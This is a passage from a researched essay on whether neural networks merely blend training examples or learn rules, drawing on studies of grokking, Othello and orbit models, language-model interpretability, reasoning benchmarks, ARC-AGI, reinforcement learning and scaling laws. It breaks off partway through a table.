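### Networks as kernel machines

A kernel machine is a program that does this kind of blending. It keeps the training examples and compares each new input x with all of them:

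y = a1·K(x, x1) + a2·K(x, x2) + … + b

The kernel, K, measures how similar two inputs are, and every other letter except x is a number set in training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that all networks trained in the standard way approximately compute this formula, whatever their design.

The proof follows the effect of each training step. Let ∇y(x) be the list of rates at which the output for x changes with each weight. A small step that corrects the output for training example xi moves the weights along ∇y(xi). The output for x then changes in proportion to ∇y(x)·∇y(xi), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This number is large if the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Adding up its values over the course of training gives the kernel:

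K(x, xi) = ∫ ∇y(x)·∇y(xi) dt

The trained network's output is the untrained network's output plus a contribution from every training example, weighted by this similarity. The result is exact only for infinitely small training steps, though Domingos considered it a good approximation in practice. He concluded that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of the training examples, and doubted the common view that deep learning discovers new ways of representing data.

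The mathematics is sound, but it supports the learning claim less than it seems to. The numbers a1, a2 and so on depend on x in Domingos's version, as the paper acknowledges, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are the same for every input. The similarity measure also comes from the network itself and can change throughout training. The theorem even covers models that extrapolate perfectly. Suppose the one-weight model y = w·x starts at w = 0 and is trained on a single example, x = 1 with target 2. Training raises w to 2, so the output for x = 10 is 20. In the theorem's terms, the model has multiplied one stored example by a similarity that is ten times larger at x = 10 than at x = 1. If the true rule is y = 2x, this answer is right even though the input is far outside the data. Domingos similarly notes that the peaks of a sine wave can be very far apart as inputs but close together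 by this measure.

A narrower result fits the critics' description better. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that if a network is extremely wide and its weights are scaled in a certain way, its measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel, hardly changes during training. The network then behaves like a kernel machine whose measure was fixed before it received any data. Under these conditions, extra width doesn't help the network learn new features, meaning internal quantities suited to the task. Networks of practical width usually do learn them, because their weights move far enough to change what the hidden layers compute. Very wide networks can too if the designer scales the weights and step sizes differently.

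### Inside and outside the data

Another way to test the learning claim is to define interpolation precisely and check whether networks do it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard geometric definition, under which a network interpolates when a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates when it lies outside. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

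A theorem shows that when points are drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions and d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 10^115 for a picture of 784 pixels. A picture falls outside the hull if it exceeds every training picture on just one weighted sum of its pixels, and with hundreds of pixels there is nearly always such a sum.

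Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the pixels with features from a trained network. With 10 features chosen at random from the 512, 90% of ImageNet test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. They concluded that current networks were already extrapolating well, so whether an input lay inside the hull was a poor guide to performance.

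This refutes the learning claim if "between" means inside the hull, but few critics mean that. Suppose all the training points lie on a circle. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbouring training points, is outside the hull, but most people would say it lies between them. Watson and Chollet's blending of neighbouring entries is closer to this second sense. A test picture can also be outside the hull just because one corner is slightly brighter than in any training picture, and recognising it would not be impressive. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also found that classifying pictures requires extrapolation, even with only 64 features, and describes the extent of that extrapolation as significant but limited. So geometry alone can't show whether a network blends examples or has learned a rule.

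### A network that learned addition modulo 113

Researchers have found the rule that a few small networks compute. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues describe the most thoroughly studied case, a one-layer transformer they trained to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13.

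The network received each number as a token that started with its own random list of 128 values, so 55 was no closer to 56 than to 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and training used 30% of them, about 3,800. Training also shrank all the weights slightly at every step, a common technique called weight decay.

The network soon gave the right answer for every training sum but did badly on the rest. Nothing seemed to change for thousands more passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers had first reported this kind of delayed jump, known as grokking, in 2022.

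By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had placed the numbers on circles. Going 55/113 of the way around a circle and then another 71/113 leads to the same point as going 13/113 of the way, so rotation takes care of the modulus automatically. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network looks up the cosine and sine of w·a and w·b for its inputs a and b, and combines them with the school formulas:

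cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

From these it computes a score, cos(w(a + b − c)), for each possible answer c. The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

With only one circle, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

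Nanda and colleagues checked this account by measuring the network and by altering it. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed simple combinations of sines and cosines with a single value of k. The two products in the cosine formula should have equal and opposite coefficients, and for k = 14 the measured ones were 44.6 and −43.6. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made it clearly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. These deletions are the strongest evidence, because they show that the network needs this method to get its answers.

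Saved copies of the network from earlier in training explained the delay. The network memorised answers until about pass 1,400. The circular method then developed steadily until about pass 9,400, without yet improving accuracy on unseen sums. That accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights than the circular method. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never got beyond memorising.

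The network succeeded because training changed which numbers it treated as close. A fixed similarity measure would not have been enough. The 113 tokens are interchangeable at the start, so a very wide network with a fixed measure could compare two sums by little more than which numbers they share. No sum that shares exactly one number with 55 + 71 has the answer 13, so those examples would favor wrong answers. Only 71 + 55 would help, and it had a 30% chance of being in the training set.

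The network's success on unseen sums can reasonably be called interpolation, because once the numbers are on circles, those sums lie between the training sums. But interpolation in this sense includes finding an exact rule that nobody supplied, so it is no longer much of a limit. A better objection is that the network is tiny and works only on a fixed set of numbers. It had met all 113 of them in training and could not take a 114th as input. Gradient descent also fails to learn other short rules, such as hidden parity, so this result doesn't make success likely on other problems.

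Later work found variations on this result. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods that transformers learn for this task, called the "Clock" and the "Pizza". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that treats grokking as competition between a memorising part of the network and a general one, in which weight decay favours whichever gets the same result with smaller weights. The theory predicted that a network could also go back from the general method to memorising, and experiments confirmed this. The survey adds that grokking also occurs outside mathematical tasks of this kind.

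### Othello boards

The hidden structure in modular addition is a formula, but other experiments looked for a hidden picture of a situation. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The transformer received only lists of moves, written using 60 different tokens, and no information about the board, colours or rules.

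After training, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. This is good evidence against memorising whole games, though different games can lead to the same position, so the network may have seen some of the test positions during training.

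They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the state of each square from the larger network's internal values. The best probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the larger network was untrained. Probes limited to weighted sums were wrong for more than 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained the difference. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white, and weighted sums are enough to read the board when discs are labelled that way.

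A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the internal values until the probe's output was a different colour for one disc. The network's moves changed to suit the altered board, which shows that the board representation helps determine the moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the term "world model" for an internal representation like this one, from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data.

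But a network that has a world model in this sense won't necessarily use it for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on Othello games, then fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on small new tasks that depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position. The trained transformer was no better at this than an untrained one, and it was worse at telling different positions apart. When they fine-tuned another network to output the whole board, its boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. It had apparently kept just enough of the board for its original task.

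### Planetary orbits

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

To find out whether the network had learned anything like gravity, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

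F = G·m1·m2/r²

where G is a constant, m1 and m2 are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, even after training on 1% of the true forces, the network predicted the others poorly. They then repeated the test on many simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. In five samples it found five different formulas, all nonsensical, and one of them was cos(cos(2.19·m1)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

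The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions barely reveals it. This could easily spoil the fitted formulas. It is a poorer explanation for the bad predictions in our solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the network was trained on some of the forces. The result is therefore good evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind its data. This isn't very surprising, since Kepler accurately described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

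*From Kepler to Newton*, a February 2026 follow-up by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, traced much of the failure to the set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were near each other, and it learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points, and a network can't calculate gravity without accurate distances.

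They made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, and they added noise to the positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these two changes, transformers learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. The third change limited how far back the network could look. In Newton's physics, for a short time step Δt, the next position depends only on the last two:

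next ≈ 2·now − previous − GM·now/r³·Δt²

M is the sun's mass and the sun is at the origin. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. The network had only the recent past to work from, so it could no longer fit an ellipse to the whole orbit. Liu and colleagues found that it instead developed internal values that represented forces.

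So the failure wasn't a general limit of transformers or gradient descent. But the results also give the critics some support, because the researchers knew which law they were looking for, and enlarging the network didn't fix the failure. In smaller tests with a simple oscillation, going beyond 8 values per token hardly improved the network's map of positions, while using fewer tokens improved it greatly. According to the researchers' fitted formula, ten times as many position tokens require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

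### Addition and rhyme in language models

Large language models are much harder to inspect, because a single unit usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others for a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

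Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 using two calculations that run side by side. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum ends in 5. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it calculates.

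The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text without sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Even if the model uses a memorised table of sums, it must also recognise when to use it.

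Lindsey and colleagues found that when a language model wrote rhyming verse, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break after a first line ending in "grab it". These features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned in the others or their method had missed the plan. Even so, the result shows that a network trained to predict the next word can prepare for later ones.

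The model also took intermediate steps within a single pass. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. A direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed, so one answer can draw on both reasoning and recall.

### Heuristics for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the four language models they studied, including two versions of Llama 3, solve problems such as 226 − 68 with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to simple rules. One unit, for instance, responds when the result of a subtraction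 lies between 150 and 180. Each rule makes certain answers a little more likely, and the model gives the right answer because many rules add to its likelihood.

This largely agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues found, since "near 92" and "ends in 5" are also heuristics. A combination of heuristics can give exact answers within a range, as it did for 36 + 59, but, unlike column addition, it may fail on longer numbers. Watson and Chollet's complaint about unreliable addition therefore has some basis in how these models calculate.

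*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared how three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, handle arithmetic problems written in symbols, words and computer code. Units shared across the three formats mostly followed the same kind of rule in each, though less consistently for division. The heuristics therefore largely don't depend on how a problem is written.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined longer sums of several numbers, where the model writes the answer piece by piece. The paper described the model's internal states using two quantities from school arithmetic, the total of each column and the carry from the column before. In 47 + 38 + 26, for example, the units add up to 21, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. The model's internal values formed groups around the ten possible digits. This suggests more structure than a loose collection of rules,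 but it doesn't prove that the model uses the school method.

### How common learned algorithms are

Inspecting a trained network works best for showing that a particular procedure exists in it. If researchers find a procedure in the network's weights, and altering it changes the output as they predicted, then training can produce that procedure. Modular addition is a clear case, and one case is enough to refute the learning claim as a statement about all trained networks.

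Failing to find a procedure proves much less than finding one, because the method may have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as a biased sample that captures a small fraction of what the model does, and their diagrams don't show why the model attends to particular earlier words. Nobody can estimate from such a sample what share of a large model's abilities comes from general procedures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still names grokking as the most complete controlled demonstration of how to track a procedure as it forms.

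Larger models don't clearly shift towards either rules or memory. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that larger models memorise more of their training text, and that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. But Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model on the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and found that the larger model had a greater share of its active features in common across languages, particularly between languages with different scripts.

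## Controlled tests of reasoning in large language models

Nobody can yet trace most of what a large language model computes, so researchers also test these models by examining their answers. A common method is to change a problem without changing the reasoning it requires. A model that solved the original by matching it to similar problems in its training data should do worse on the changed version.

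### School problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates, and a program filled in new names and numbers. The program made 50 versions of each template, giving 50 sets of 100 problems. The new numbers stayed in about the same range as the originals because the aim was to test reasoning, not arithmetic.

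Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on sets of problems made by changing the names and numbers in existing ones, and every model's score varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new versions. The researchers suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, scored only negligibly lower on the new versions.

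Chance alone produces much of the spread between sets, so the spread is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model had a fixed 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. Chance doesn't explain why so many models found the original problems easier. Leakage of those problems into the training data would explain it, but leakage affects only the score on that one test.

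Other versions added conditions. If a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, 60 minutes cost $36. If the price falls to $0.50 after 10 minutes, the answer is $31. If it falls again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, the answer is $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 makes it $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and it fell faster as the problems got longer.

The most damaging change was adding a remark that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did significantly worse. Most models did no better when shown eight worked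 solutions to other versions of the same question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The kiwi result is good evidence that models in 2024 often tried to use every number in a problem in their calculations. Schoolchildren do this too. In a French study from around 1980, most pupils told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats used those numbers to calculate an age for the captain.

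Later models seem to fall for such traps less often. *BrainBench* (2026) includes a group of questions overloaded with red herrings, on which GPT-4o Mini, from 2024, scored 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, scored 93%. But on questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-4o Mini scored 73%, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 47% with extended reasoning on.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple that included several of the same researchers published a test that drew far more attention. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made larger one step at a time, and a program checked every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31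 for five disks and 255 for eight.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, against similar models that don't. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Above a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers suggested that current methods may be meeting fundamental barriers.

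*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is present. With a boat that holds three, six or more pairs cannot cross, yet the test counted every such case as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases and noted that the models had mostly failed even with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

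Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or cut their answers short. At ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, so it can't explain failures at eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Cutting an answer short would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't explain a wrong move in the middle.

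Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always got it right. This shows that they could state the method, but the program is in many textbooks, so they may have recalled it. The Apple test measured something closer to carrying out a known procedure hundreds of times without a mistake.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and supplied the current position with each request. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. That version is easy because one pair can stay in the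 boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which shows that the size of a puzzle is a poor guide to how hard it is.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system requested one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a four-vote lead cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 100 million. Small models without extended reasoning were good enough. The designers split the task into steps themselves, so the success was the whole system's and is little evidence of whether a model could have organised the work.

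Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, gives a better comparison with later models. The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. In Apple's test, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy had collapsed by 30 blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later tests by other researchers, frontier models could solve versions with up to 477 blocks.

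Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocks World puzzles, in which it had to dig out target blocks and stack them. It solved some puzzles with more than 100 target blocks in the fewest possible moves. They also rewrote the puzzles as abstract operations on a graph, without mentioning blocks or towers, so that anything memorized about Blocks World would be less useful. The model still solved large puzzles, but it began to fail at around 90 target blocks and failed consistently above 150.

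About 58% of the plans in the main series worked, and only 21% of the puzzles got an optimal one, although the paper's summary describes near-perfect precision. When two target blocks were in the same tower, working plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. The model seems to have had a good method for puzzles with the targets in separate towers and a clumsier one for puzzles with both in the same tower.

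### ARC-AGI

All these puzzles are well known, so a critic can say that the models had seen something similar. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to avoid this problem. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be that the largest shape turns red and the others disappear.

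The third version of ARC-AGI, from March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what their actions do and what the goal is, then reach it. The score depends on whether they finish and how many actions they need compared with people. People can solve all the games. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% that spring.

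The table gives some later scores from the results page of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
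| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6's score depended heavily on the software connecting the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In a run with preserved reasoning, the model needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

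In its notes, the model invented a compact shorthand for the objects in each game, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. Its play is hard to describe as blending stored examples, since it had to find the rules by acting. It is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's remark in March that models have very little ability to recombine their knowledge at test time. Watson and Chollet's narrower claim about a network that only retrieves what it has stored may still be true, but it no longer describes the leading models as people use them.

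A critic can reply that developers had six months to train on the published games, so the format was familiar even if the test games weren't. A high score on one version of the test also doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November, scored 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. ARC Prize itself doesn't call GPT-6 a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations.

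### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on their own successful attempts. This suggests a more precise version of the "filter" complaint, that the training may only select from answers the base model (the model before this training) could already produce.

Researchers compare base and trained models with a measure called pass@k. A model tries each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, while the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

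In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, using tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts per problem. The base models were also already fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason, and can narrow the range of problems they solve.

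With so many attempts, a model might get the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound throughout. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, because a program has to pass every test.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same view for short training. It examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement came from learning to format answers correctly, though longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

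Other studies found larger gains from longer or better organised training. In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in the ProRL paper that prolonged training on a wide mix of tasks let a small model solve problems its base model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can also extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), however, argues that reinforcement learning constrains models.

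Results also depend on the choice of test. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without extended reasoning, allowing both the same total number of tokens. On an older set of competition problems, the two did about equally well at pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The reasoning models did better on newer competitions and medium-sized puzzles. The older problems may have been in the training data, which would have helped the ordinary models find a correct solution through repeated attempts.

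The claim that reinforcement learning only filters is well supported for the short training runs and small or medium-sized models that Yue and colleagues studied, but not in general. It also becomes less meaningful as solutions get longer. A base model with a 50% chance of getting each of 30 steps right will produce the whole solution about once in a billion attempts. If training raises that chance to 99% per step, the model succeeds 74% of the time. This could still be called filtering, since the solution was always possible, but in practice nobody could have obtained it from the base model.

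### Humanity's First Exam

Pass@k gives a model credit for being right once, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models are right every time. Its 544 easy questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

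The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, and that one of the weaker models scored 18.6%. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four independent answers right has only an 89% chance of getting all four right.

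Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This suggests that many of the remaining errors come from misperceiving the pictures rather than from reasoning badly about them. For example, if a model miscounts the steaming mugs in a picture, reasoning longer from that count won't correct it.

The exam can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Kelly (2026) noted in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models had made significant progress on the exam's questions over six months.

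### What a failed test can show

A failed test shows only that a particular model, with particular training and amount of computation, didn't do the task. The scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026 would be expected whether networks could never learn such games or were about to learn them.

Early failure on a new test is even less informative because researchers often discard questions that current models can answer, which makes the test hard for those models by design. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, tries to separate whether a question is sound from whether it is hard for models, by first checking that it is clear and that people can answer it. In the pilot, many apparent failures of perception came from badly specified questions.

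A model's success on a test also needs checking. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals. One cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with its hoof. Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's posture changed, and usually got the answer wrong when the questioner didn't know it.

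Researchers could better test for a limit by training networks that differ only in size on data they control. The task would get harder in small steps, every instance would have a solution, and the test instances would be new. If larger networks solve harder instances, size helps. If all of them fail at the same point even as the number of weights grows a thousandfold, adding more probably won't help. The researchers would then vary the data, the input format and the number of written steps one at a time. The follow-up work on planetary orbits did some of this.

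Comparing successive commercial models can't replace a controlled experiment. GPT-6 differs from GPT-5.5 in its training, the software around it and, presumably, its size. Its success on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that the earlier failure wasn't permanent, but not which of these changes overcame it.

Even a well-controlled series covers only the sizes that someone has trained. Extending the conclusion to every size also requires a reason why larger networks would fail. Such reasons exist for hidden parity and serial problems in a single forward pass, but nobody has given a comparable one for the kiwi problem or the Tower of Hanoi with written steps.

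## Measurements of whether performance levels off with scale

Researchers have trained many series of networks that differ only in size and training data, but mostly to measure how well they predict text rather than how well they reason. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A network that always assigned the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that always assigned it 10% would have a loss of about 2.3. If the saturation claim holds for prediction, the loss should stop falling as networks grow.

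### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted the results with a formula of a kind known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

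In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit. They recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and got noticeably different constants.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

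The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The resulting constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight. The team's other methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model it built on the results. The new constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio barely depends on the amount of compute, so one ratio can serve for small and large budgets.

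With the new constants, the predicted loss for a model like Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is 1.974. Of this, 1.817 is the floor, 0.081 comes from limited size and 0.075 from limited data. The table shows the same calculation for models with ten and a hundred times as many weights and tokens.

| Weights | Tokens | Loss (Besiroglu) | Loss (Hoffmann) |
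|---|---|---|---|
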